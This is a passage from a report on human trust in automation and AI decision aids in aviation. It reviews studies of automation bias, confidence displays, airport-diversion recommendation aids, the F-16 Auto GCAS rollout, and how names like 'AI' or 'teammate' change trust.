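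ENAC, the French civil aviation university that hosted the project's second trial, describes a system in which one program calculates conflict-free paths and another ranks them by controllers' preferences. For the two crossing aircraft, such a system could put "turn B left" first for a controller who likes that solution. This would not add distance or reduce separation, because turning A right works equally well. If one solution were clearly better, the designers would have to decide how far a controller's preference should move it down the list.

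## Explanations and confidence displays for pilots

The MUFASA trials gave controllers only workable advice, but researchers have given pilots false warnings and bad recommendations in simulated flights, and many pilots have followed them. Two obvious remedies are to explain the advice and to show how confident the system is in it. Confidence displays have the better record, although few experiments have tested them.

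### A false engine fire

The early studies concerned conventional cockpit automation. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) described two errors that people make when they use automated prompts instead of looking for themselves: following a wrong prompt (a commission error) and missing a problem because no prompt appeared (an omission error). The researchers gave pilots used to screen-based cockpits opportunities to make both errors.

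Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the engine-alert screen showed a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, but nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

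The pilots' own answers showed that they had broken a rule they believed in when they shut down a healthy engine. This is evidence against calling the shutdown a sensible precaution, though it could be one if ignoring a real fire would be much worse. A single staged event cannot show how often pilots would shut down a healthy engine on real flights.

Mosier and colleagues also tried making some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect.

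### Better on average, worse when it mattered

Pilots are hard to recruit, so the same research group used students for a larger comparison with and without an aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes 80 undergraduates who tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It was silent for six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always right.

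| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.9 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Aviation Today reported the error rates as a warning about modern cockpits but left out the last row, which shows that the students with the aid did better overall. They scored almost exactly what the aid would have scored alone, 88 out of 100, so their monitoring added very little. If they had handled the other 12 events correctly, as the unaided students nearly always did, they would have scored 95.

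On average, these students estimated that 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. They might have scored as slightly distrustful on a trust questionnaire, yet they followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

### Can training prevent it?

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions could not prevent it. If they are right, an airline cannot rely on experienced crews to catch an AI system's mistakes.

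Another of Skitka's experiments supports most of this but gives some hope for training. It involved 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. A second person made no significant difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen. The content of the training did matter:

| What the researchers told students | Wrong instructions followed, of six |
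|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the other instruments | 3.84 |
| You must check it | 3.31 |
| You must check it, and people tend to make these two errors | 2.59 |

Training that described the bias cut commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary training. Students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and no version of the training reduced omission errors. These results are compatible with the review if "prevent" means eliminate, but a one-third reduction from a short briefing would still be useful. One session is not enough to show whether the effect would last through months of flying with an aid that was nearly always right.

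The omission result makes sense because a wrong instruction at least gives the person something to check. When the aid is silent, the person has to keep watching everything, which is the work the aid was meant to spare them.

### An icing aid that showed its confidence

Ice buildup on an aircraft's wing or tail can cause a stall. Pilots generally lower the nose to recover from a wing stall and raise it to recover from a tail stall, so a mistaken diagnosis can be worse than none.

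Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested decision aids for in-flight icing with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing problem, and nine had a command display that recommended a response. Accurate information from either display helped, but when the information was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with command displays.

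Five years later, McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting trust calibration and the effective use of decision aids*, tried to reduce that harm. Their aid used a neural network, a kind of machine learning, to help pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator with a moving cockpit. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others also had a display showing the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time.

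The pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it was not working. The last result may matter most for safety, because a pilot who has followed wrong advice can still recover by abandoning it early enough.

Stalls and reversals measure over-reliance only indirectly. A pilot can follow wrong advice without stalling, or reverse a response that was their own idea. The display also combined the confidence for the current case with its recent trend, so the comparison cannot show which helped. Still, the study measured pilots' behavior as well as their beliefs, and both improved.

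Like the hypothetical controller who knew only the aid's average, the pilots who knew only the overall figure had no reason to treat one recommendation differently from another.

### Confidence scores against explanations

Outside aviation, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested explanations and confidence displays on the same kind of task in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Participants used eight facts, such as age, occupation and education, to predict whether people in American census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year. A machine-learning model made the same prediction.

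In the first experiment, 72 people recruited online worked with the model. Some saw its confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these numbers were accurate. They also gave participants training and statistics about each attribute to help them perform about as well as the model. This matters because in many earlier experiments the AI was far better than the person, so anything that made people follow it more would improve their results.

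The confidence scores improved calibration, meaning that people trusted the model more when it was more likely to be right. This held even when participants had to decide whether to delegate the prediction without seeing it. But better calibration did not make the final decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the model tended to struggle with the same cases, so correctly distrusting a doubtful prediction did not help when a person's own guess was equally doubtful.

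The second kind of help was a local explanation, which shows how much each fact contributed to one prediction. It had no perceivable effect on calibration. In theory, it should also have helped, because seeing that no fact points strongly either way should put the user on guard.

The task is very different from flying an aircraft, and a better explanation might have worked. The result is also old by AI standards, and current systems can produce explanations in ordinary language. These could be easier to follow, but they would not necessarily be better at exposing mistakes.

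For a master's thesis, Ternus (2024) tested an assistance system with 18 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator, showing one group more explanatory detail than the other. Pilots were willing to use the system and rated its interface as easy to use, but the extra detail made no significant difference to how trustworthy they found it. The groups did differ in whether they felt they had enough information to form adequate trust. These were questionnaire ratings from a small sample, so they cannot show whether the explanations helped pilots reject bad advice. Richer explanations also failed to raise trust in the tests of controllers.

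### Recommending an airport or helping the pilot choose one

*Beyond Recommendations*, the study that included the Hanover diversion, tested whether an aid should give pilots a finished answer. The participants were 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, and all but two were first officers. Each flew alone in a desktop A320 simulator, with the diversion aid on a tablet beside it.

Every version of the aid had a map and a table of nearby airports, showing weather, runways, flying time and remaining fuel. The AI versions added yellow and red highlights to possible problems, such as a strong crosswind. The researchers assigned eight pilots to each version:

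| Version | Before the emergency | During the emergency | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No aid | Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | No aid | Up to three recommended airports, with highlights | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Table with highlights | Highlights adjusted to the emergency, but no recommendation | 4 of 8 |
| Both | Table with highlights | Up to three recommended airports, with highlights | 3 of 8 |

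Continuous support was meant to help pilots reason forwards, from the facts to a decision. Pilots already do this in normal flight by keeping a possible diversion in mind. When given a finished recommendation, they tend to start from it and look for reasons to reject it.

When Hamburg closed, the aid recommended Hanover, but other flights bound for Hamburg would also be heading there. The researchers had told pilots that the aid accounted only for factors in the table, which did not include traffic. Six of the eight pilots given recommendations alone still chose Hanover without thinking about traffic. Three pilots in that group ignored the recommendations while generating their own options, and two of them did think of traffic.

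The increase from one pilot to six is statistically significant (p = 0.02), although it would narrowly miss significance after a strict correction for the study's three comparisons with the baseline. The evidence favoring continuous support over recommendations is much weaker. If ten of those 16 pilots were going to choose Hanover whichever version they had, random assignment would put at least six of them in the recommendations group about 30% of the time.

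Continuous support also introduced its own bias. The aid marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Pilots in the baseline group mentioned the wet runway briefly or not at all. Many of those with highlights knew it was harmless but found the colour hard to ignore, and one said that it made them look at Hanover. A designer's choice of what to colour red can therefore push people towards an answer even when the aid gives no recommendation.

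#### Decision times

Recommendations saved pilots less time than expected. After an engine failure near Geneva, pilots with any version of the AI decided faster than the baseline group, by an average of 85 seconds with recommendations alone, 99 with continuous support alone and 119 with both.

In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone. Many of them had already chosen Casablanca as the place to go in an urgent emergency, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots without that preparation had to check the recommendation first. This difference and the 85-second difference in the Geneva scenario are significant only at the lenient 10% level that the paper sometimes uses.

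When Hamburg closed, pilots were not in a hurry, and the versions did not differ in speed. Continuous support had also done little to help them prepare, because they had planned for an emergency that required landing quickly and now needed an airport close to their destination.

#### What the pilots wanted to know

Thirty of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the baseline version provided. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. One pilot feared the reaction "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover." All the pilots accepted the highlights, although some disagreed with particular ones.

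Only three pilots wondered why the aid had recommended a particular airport, while 17 asked what its figures included, such as whether the flying time allowed for the approach or whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. These questions have short factual answers, so a manufacturer could answer most of them with clear labels, without explaining the algorithm.

Pilots could also edit the criteria behind the recommendations. Some did so because their favourite airport was not on the list, and when the aid then recommended it, they took this as confirmation. But a recommendation that appears only after the pilot has relaxed the criteria provides little independent evidence. One pilot who could not get the aid to recommend a preferred airport reconsidered the decision, which was probably a better use of the aid.

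The study is limited because it did not reproduce the two-pilot crew of a real airliner, and its "AI" was a hand-tuned scoring formula, although its many criteria made it hard to follow. The study also did not test recommendations without highlights, so it cannot show whether the highlights, which partly explained the recommendations, increased or reduced over-reliance.

### Why explanations can increase agreement with wrong advice

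An explanation usually lists reasons for the advice it accompanies, but wrong advice can also have good reasons behind it. Hanover had suitable weather and good ground connections to Hamburg. An explanation that listed these facts would have been accurate, but it could not have mentioned the traffic. More detail about the aid's reasoning would have made Hanover look better supported without revealing this problem.

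Many people also do not study the explanation closely. *Beyond Recommendations* cites earlier research in which explanations led people, including experts working in their own field, to trust advice blindly. If users take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, they will agree more often whether the advice is right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment on detecting deception that showed this pattern. The AI was right 87% of the time, and people working alone were right 51% of the time. Showing people the AI's predictions, its accuracy or various explanations made them accept its answers more often, including the wrong ones. Their accuracy still improved because the AI was much more accurate than they were.

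Pilots and controllers would gain far less from this kind of general persuasion because they are already good at their jobs. In the invented storm example, the aid is right 88% of the time and the controller 85%. If an explanation raised acceptance from 60% to 80%, regardless of the weather or whether the advice was right, the controller would make only 0.6 more correct decisions per hundred, while over-reliance would rise from 60% to 80%.

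Explanations can still help when they make mistakes easier to see, as the circles around Hawk's relevant aircraft did. The diversion aid could similarly display a plain statement beside each recommendation that it ignores traffic. The pilots had heard something similar at the start of the session, but a reminder when they are deciding might work better. Telling people why an aid makes mistakes can also change how much they trust it, even if its particular answers aren't explained.

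### What a confidence display needs

A confidence score helps only if it is accurate. Of all the recommendations shown with 80% confidence, about 80% should turn out to be right. The scores must also differ between easy and hard cases. The invented controller, who is right 85% of the time alone, should accept advice whenever the aid's true chance of being right is higher than that. The outcome then depends on what the display shows:

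| What the display shows | In ordinary conditions (true accuracy 95%) | In storms (true accuracy 60%) | What the controller accepts | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate confidence | 95% | 60% | Advice in ordinary conditions | 93 |
| Overall average | 88% | 88% | Everything | 88 |
| Overconfidence in storms | 95% | 90% | Everything | 88 |
| Underconfidence in ordinary conditions | 80% | 60% | Nothing | 85 |

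Overconfidence during storms has the same effect as showing only the average, and may be worse in practice because a specific number appears to be based on specific knowledge.

Accurate confidence scores are hard to produce. *Beyond Recommendations* notes that models can be wrong with high confidence. A model calculates its confidence from the same inputs as its answer, so a missing or faulty input can make both wrong. Traffic, for example, would not have lowered the diversion aid's confidence in Hanover. A system fed by a broken sensor, as MCAS was, might also show high confidence unless its designers had added a separate check on the sensor.

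Confidence scores are also hard to verify in rare conditions. If an aid made 20 recommendations in storms and 12 were right, its true accuracy in storms could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Developers can collect more cases in simulators, as long as the simulated storms resemble real ones.

Even an accurate score does not stop people from making mistakes. In Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, 41 students looked at simulated radar images for one second each and decided whether they contained a military target. An aid reported its confidence that a target was present, and the researchers made those scores accurate. Students followed them sensibly, reporting more targets when confidence was higher. But they also became more likely to report a target in an empty image, which the paper treats as a cost of showing confidence.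 These are the results for the clearer images:

| Confidence shown | Empty images, of 24 | Share of empty images where students reported a target | Approximate false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6 | 63% | 3.8 |
| 50% | 12 | 40% | 4.8 |
| 25% | 18 | 26% | 4.7 |

The rate of false reports rose, but their number did not, because images with high confidence were seldom empty. Some of the increase in the rate is expected when people make good use of accurate odds. It would be a serious problem only if a false report had severe consequences, as shutting down an engine can. In that case, a pilot should require more confidence before acting or look for other evidence.

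To benefit from a confidence display, a person also needs a good alternative to the advice. Knowing that the model had low confidence was of little use to people guessing incomes, who could do no better on their own. Pilots in the icing study could see how the aircraft responded and try something else if their first action failed. This difference may explain why calibration improved in both studies but performance improved only in the icing study.

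Pilots need time to read a confidence display. A confidence trend can help during an approach if a glance is enough, but a pilot responding to a stall cannot stop to interpret a graph. Designers can also make people think by hiding a recommendation until the user has made an initial choice, or by imposing a short wait, but these methods take time too. According to *Beyond Recommendations*, they reduce over-reliance, but users dislike them.

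Several pilots in the diversion study suggested seeing the aid's recommendation only after reaching their own decision. Some compared this to good practice between crew members. One said a captain should not name a preferred airport first, because the first officer may just agree. In an urgent emergency, the same rule would work only if the pilot had a choice ready before the aid made its recommendation.

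## How fighter pilots came to trust automatic ground avoidance

A pilot about to hit the ground has no time to weigh a recommendation or read a confidence display, and may be unconscious. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) therefore takes control and flies the aircraft clear. It is conventional automation rather than AI, because engineers wrote its rules and it did not learn them from data.

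Auto GCAS is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious after a hard turn. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the *Auto GCAS* page of Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with NASA and the Air Force. Pilots still put up "fierce resistance" to the idea, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), an ASASI presentation for air-safety investigators. The system entered service on the F-16 in 2014, and most of that resistance had gone within a few years.

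### How the system works

Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe the sequence:

1. The navigation system places the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. The software projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby ground, based on where the aircraft is and how it is manoeuvring.
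4. It compares the path with the profile, allowing for errors in the map, the sensors and its own model of a recovery.
5. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level at the last moment and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity.
6. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

Two arrowheads, called chevrons, warn the pilot that a recovery is coming. They move in from the sides of the head-up display and meet when the pull-up begins. The pilot can override the recovery or switch the system off.

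### Why it acts so late

The designers required the system first to do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, then not to impede the mission, and only then to avoid collisions. They put its main purpose last because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. A system that could prevent 98% of crashes but was on for only half of all flights would prevent about 49%, assuming equal risk on every flight. One that could prevent only 90% would save far more pilots if they always left it on.

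In 1997, an American team working with Sweden ran flight tests to find out what pilots would regard as an interruption. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort, and rated their anxiety to show whether they had acted sooner or later than they intended. The team found that an automatic recovery was acceptable if it was aggressive and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would clear the ground.

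Earlier designers had defined nuisance by height, which works badly because the height a pilot needs depends on the dive. For an immediate 5g pull-up over flat ground at constant speed, the height lost is:

**Height lost = (speed² ÷ g) × ln[(5 − cos of the dive angle) ÷ 4]**

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and ln is the natural logarithm. At 400 knots, ignoring the time it takes to roll level, this gives:

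| Dive angle | Height needed to pull up | Height 1.5 seconds earlier | Height 2 seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 50 feet | 230 feet | 290 feet |
| 30° | 470 feet | 970 feet | 1,140 feet |
| 45° | 1,000 feet | 1,720 feet | 1,960 feet |

A system that always acted at 1,000 feet would leave no margin in the steepest dive and would take control about eight seconds earlier than necessary in the shallowest. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so they would find many of these early interventions a nuisance.

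The last column shows the problem with warnings. Even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to react consistently, so a useful warning has to come half a second before the pilot would consider it necessary. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no warning system can be free of nuisance alerts. This conclusion may be slightly too strong, because the tests measured when pilots would pull up themselves, and a pilot might accept a warning a little earlier.

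Niedober and colleagues credit ground-warning systems with significantly reducing ground collisions in aviation generally, but pilots switched them off because of nuisance alerts. A military study in 2005–06 found that the crash rate had not changed despite numerous such systems. Warnings also can't help an unconscious pilot, whereas the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can, because it pulls the aircraft up itself. But an unwanted 5g pull-up disrupts a flight far more than a false alert does, so Auto GCAS had to meet a stricter standard for avoiding unwanted activations.

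Like MCAS on the 737 MAX, Auto GCAS can move the aircraft against the pilot's commands. But the Air Force told pilots it existed, the chevrons showed when it was about to act, and its designers made avoiding harm their first priority.

### The test pilots' verdict

In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots before the automatic ground avoidance system entered service. All had flown with it at least once, and they had worked with it for a median of two and a half years. The researchers used questionnaires and interviews, and observed test missions and social events.

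Eleven pilots marked on a graph how much they had trusted the system at first and how much they trusted it now, compared with what they thought it could do. They tended to start with too little trust and end with slightly less than the system deserved. Koltai and colleagues call this calibration, but because the pilots estimated both trust and capability themselves, the graph shows only that they felt their trust was about right. It doesn't show whether their trust matched a record of the system's failures.

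*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that 15 test pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots had also seen it work reliably in tests, and the chevrons helped them anticipate its actions. They recognised its manoeuvre, a wings-level 5g pull-up, because pilots learn to do the same.

This is a form of strategic conformance, since the system copied both the pilots' timing and their technique. Conformance was easier to achieve here than in air traffic control, where experienced controllers solve the same conflict in different ways. Pilots about to hit the ground mostly want the same thing, so one design could suit nearly all of them.

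Some of the test pilots' comments raised concerns. Three of the 15 thought the system would change how pilots fly, and one said he was now more comfortable flying lower. Pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default, because people might use them to judge how close to the ground they could get. Several praised the system as a benefit for their colleagues without mentioning their own safety. Some people in the Air Force believed that these crashes "weed out the weak", which would make accepting the system seem like admitting weakness.

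Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people who helped develop a system may be biased in its favour. Squadron pilots had not helped develop the automatic ground avoidance system, and some had heard rumours that it did not work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed were fitted with it.

### Three years in the squadrons

From 2015 to 2018, researchers studied the system in operational units, sampling about 500 F-16 pilots in all. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021), a presentation from the Air Force Research Laboratory, summarises the results.

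| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Knowledge of the system | Little, with much confusion | Growing | System taught as part of pilot training |

Lyons does not define the activation rate, but it is probably the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery.

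The system's introduction began badly. In the first year, policies varied between units, some units flew with the system off or disabled it for formation flying, and early errors caused uncertainty. But pilots respected the test community that had vouched for the system, liked the chevrons and saw a strong case for having it. Koltai and colleagues had found that test pilots were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it than if a manager or engineer did.

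*Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* (Richardson, 2017) analysed answers from 142 F-16 pilots soon after the system entered service, apparently from the same first-year survey. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019), also based on 142 pilots, found that pilots who considered the system more useful tended to use it more. But a single survey cannot show whether pilots used the system because they found it useful or came to find it useful by using it.

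In the second year, instructors had pilots practise with a related function that lets them trigger an automated recovery themselves. Pilots could now feel what a recovery was like without first getting into danger. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that the Air Force and its partners had demonstrated both functions in 2010, in more than 2,000 automatic recoveries. Stories of rescues were also spreading, and Lyons calls one of them, a student's rescue captured on video, the tipping point.

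A new kind of nuisance activation worried pilots that year. By the third year trust was already very high, although a fix was still on the way. Pilots understood the problem, could predict it and had some control over it. This fits Lee and See's finding that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault and can work around it.

The rise in trust is probably real, since both the surveys and the interviews found it and the change was large. Its size is uncertain because Lyons gives descriptions instead of scores. Lyons also does not say whether the same pilots took part each year. The number surveyed fell by almost half, and if sceptics were more likely to drop out, trust would appear to rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

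By the third year, pilots were also using the chevrons for strafing (firing at ground targets from low altitude), in both training and operations. This could be a sensible use of a warning cue or the kind of dependence some test pilots had feared. Koltai and colleagues had proposed a simulator experiment that would help distinguish the two by comparing how low pilots flew with and without the chevrons.

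### The rescues

In May 2016, a foreign student training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in a high-speed turn, and his F-16 dived towards the ground. Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and began to pull up. The student then regained consciousness and pulled up harder. *Automation saves another pilot*, from the American private pilots' association AOPA, reports that the Air Force declassified the cockpit video that year. The student and his instructor also visited the test pilots and engineers at Edwards Air Force Base, as Thuloweit describes in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

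The official totals differ slightly. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, so the current total could be higher. Lockheed Martin has also credited the system with saving a disoriented F-22 pilot in June 2020, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*.

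These counts do not measure reliability, because they leave out crashes that the system failed to prevent. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, but that figure comes from the design and past accidents, not from the system's record in service. Even 12 successes in 12 emergencies would be weak evidence for 98%, since a system that worked only 80% of the time would have a 7% chance of the same result.

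The military is still expanding its use of automatic ground avoidance. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the Navy would begin fitting the system to two types of jet. This shows that the people who buy military aircraft have confidence in it, though pilots may not share their view.

### What caused the acceptance?

The most popular explanation for this trust is the rescues. Pilots themselves said that an early rescue raised trust in the first year, that the student's rescue was the tipping point in the second, and that its video had become "kind of legendary" by the third. But people can misjudge their own reasons, as the controllers did when they misdescribed how they solved conflicts. The researchers also did not compare pilots who had seen the video with pilots who had not.

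Over the same period, more pilots experienced a recovery, instructors taught the system better, and pilots learned to predict what it would do. Any of these changes could have raised trust, and the field study does not show how much each contributed. The effect of visible rescues is particularly hard to separate from the effect of good performance, because each rescue is also an example of the system performing well.

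The test pilots came to trust the system before it had rescued anyone in service, so visible rescues were not necessary for trust. They had instead tested it themselves, repeatedly. Most squadron pilots could not do that, and the video may have been the closest substitute. This would explain why it mattered so much to them, although the two groups also differed in experience and in their ties to the project.

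The override probably made the system easier to accept, but it cannot by itself explain why trust rose, because pilots had it from the beginning. It may have become more useful once they understood the system well enough to know when to override it. Testing how much the override mattered would require a similar group of pilots without one, and the Air Force is unlikely to create such a group for an experiment.

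Orders from senior leaders explain why the Air Force adopted Auto GCAS better than they explain why pilots came to trust it. In 2003 the Secretary of Defense told the armed services to halve their accidents, and the 2005–06 study concluded that fighters could meet that goal only with Auto GCAS. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for most Air Force fighters, reports an estimate that each dollar spent would save $65 in replacement aircraft. The Air Force then installed the system while many pilots still doubted it. Orders could not make pilots believe that the system worked, but they could make them practise recoveries, which may have built trust indirectly.

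Because units differed in the first year, researchers could have checked whether trust rose first in the squadrons where certain things happened first, if they had recorded which squadrons kept the system on, which trained with it early and when each saw the video. Lyons reports no such comparison.

The most plausible explanation is that pilots tolerated Auto GCAS because it rarely got in their way, and that experience and rescues then convinced them it was worth having. In Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust*, Lyons contrasts the system with the cartoon paper clip that used to interrupt computer users, which had "zero shared intent with its users". A fighter pilot can see at once that Auto GCAS is there to keep them alive.

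Pilots can still trust the system too much. In an Air Force Research Laboratory article on tests of the F-35 version, a test pilot named Hamilton warned that pilots "cannot use Auto GCAS as a crutch". Nobody has published the data on flying height that would show whether pilots rely on it this way.

### Why an airline decision aid is different

NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that engineers see no reason airliners could not carry similar technology, though pilots insist on final authority. The success of Auto GCAS is much weaker evidence of whether pilots would accept a system that recommends airports or routes.

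The biggest difference is that a decision aid's successes are hard to see. When Auto GCAS pulls an F-16 out of a dive with an unconscious pilot on board, everyone knows the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. It is harder to tell whether a diversion aid helped by recommending a good airport, because the crew might have chosen the same airport anyway, and a different one might have been just as good. In the invented storm example, sensible use of the aid added eight correct decisions per hundred, but the controller would struggle to identify them.

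Bad advice is much easier to notice than good advice, especially if it leads to a fuel shortage or a complaint. Pilots would therefore hear more about the aid's failures than its successes, and Lee and See found that a system's worst behaviour already affects trust more than its typical behaviour does.

Auto GCAS acts only when almost nothing else would work, so a pilot loses little by letting it fly for a few seconds. A diversion aid also gives advice when the pilot has time and other good options, and even one that is usually right could make a decision worse by drawing the pilot's attention away from the traffic at Hanover. It would also need to account for weather, passengers and the airline's costs, so its purpose would be less obvious than that of a system that only avoids the ground.

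The pilots differ too. Nearly every test pilot Koltai and colleagues studied mentioned a colleague who had died in this kind of crash. Few airline pilots have such a personal reason to want a diversion aid. Fighter pilots also belong to a small community where good stories spread quickly.

An airline could make the quiet successes more visible by replaying past diversions and comparing what the aid would have recommended with what the crews did. Pilots could then question its choices without pressure. The airline would need to include the aid's mistakes, because pilots would learn little from successes alone about how often it is right. An aid that was right only 60% of the time would still produce 12 impressive examples in every 20 cases.

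## Experiments on how wording changes trust

An airline can choose what to call a diversion aid and how to introduce it to pilots. Researchers have tested such choices by describing the same system differently to different people. If people trust the system more when it is called a "teammate" than when it is called a "tool", the wording must be the cause, because the system is the same. Descriptions that contain real information, such as when an aid tends to fail, could be more useful than a new label by helping people decide which advice to accept.

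### "AI", "algorithm" or "computer program"

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) compared ten names for software that makes or supports decisions. In the first experiment, 397 people, mostly in the UK, each saw one name and rated what it brought to mind. "Artificial intelligence" sounded more humanlike than most of the other names, and more capable than "algorithm", "automated system" or "decision support system". But when participants compared the system with a human on 13 tasks, such as reading X-rays, the name made no significant difference. The comparison may have led them to think of every version as "not a human".

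In the second experiment, 622 people read about a decision affecting an employee. Either a human manager or a system, which was given one of six names, assigned the employee to check a machine component or judged his performance from recorded calls. Participants trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". The paper reports this as an overall effect, but because of how its analysis is set up, the result applies to the performance review. "Sophisticated statistical model" was the most trusted system name for that task but the least trusted for assigning the machine check, which is closer to aviation work.

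In earlier research, people trusted an algorithm about as much as a manager to assign work. Langer and colleagues found the same when the system was called a "computer program" or "robot", but significantly lower trust than in a manager for the other four names. With only about 44 people for each combination of name and task, some of these differences are probably noise. The participants were members of the public who never used a system.

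Newer experiments have found that names can also affect use. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which people consistently preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot". But the two words suggest different products, so participants may have been making a sensible guess about which would do the job better.

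*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,167 people received incentives for their choices in financial or healthcare tasks. Participants used an algorithm more when it was labeled as learning. If a developer had frozen a model before approval, that label would mislead pilots, who might expect the model to improve with every flight.

Evidence from professionals is scarce. HealthExec's *Name game* describes a survey of 93 clinical staff at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Their attitudes to decision support were much the same whether the researchers called it AI or "augmented human intelligence". The survey could have missed a small difference, but it gives airlines little reason to expect that renaming an AI tool would change operators' attitudes much.

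### Tools, teammates and employees

"Teammate" suggests how people should work with a system, so it could affect more than their first impression. In one experiment in *What’s in a Name?* (2026), 505 American students imagined an AI joining their team as either a "tool" or a "teammate". The "teammate" seemed more capable of planning and acting for itself, which the researchers call agency, and students who perceived more agency rated the AI more favourably. But the label also had a separate negative effect:

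| Students' rating | Effect through perceived agency | Separate effect of "teammate" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 | −0.33 |
| Intention to interact | +0.13 | −0.35 | −0.22 |

The sums don't include any effect of seeing the AI as having feelings. Even so, the paper's conclusion that "teammate" may enhance acceptance seems too favorable, since the students were if anything slightly less willing to work with the AI when it was called a teammate.

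Those students had no mistakes to catch, but *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested behaviour by giving human resources and finance managers five documents containing deliberate errors. Researchers told them that the documents came from an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. Across the full sample of 1,261 managers, the stated source made no significant difference.

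The results were different among the 23% of managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts. When the documents came from an "AI employee" instead of an "AI tool", these managers caught 16% fewer errors, a drop of 7 percentage points, which implies a fall from about 44% of errors to 37%. Their requests for additional review rose by 22 points, and they assigned 9 points less responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

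Wiles and colleagues suggest that people treat a tool's output as their own work but an employee's output as someone else's. But an AI cannot be disciplined or lose its job, so the manager who signs the document is still responsible for it.

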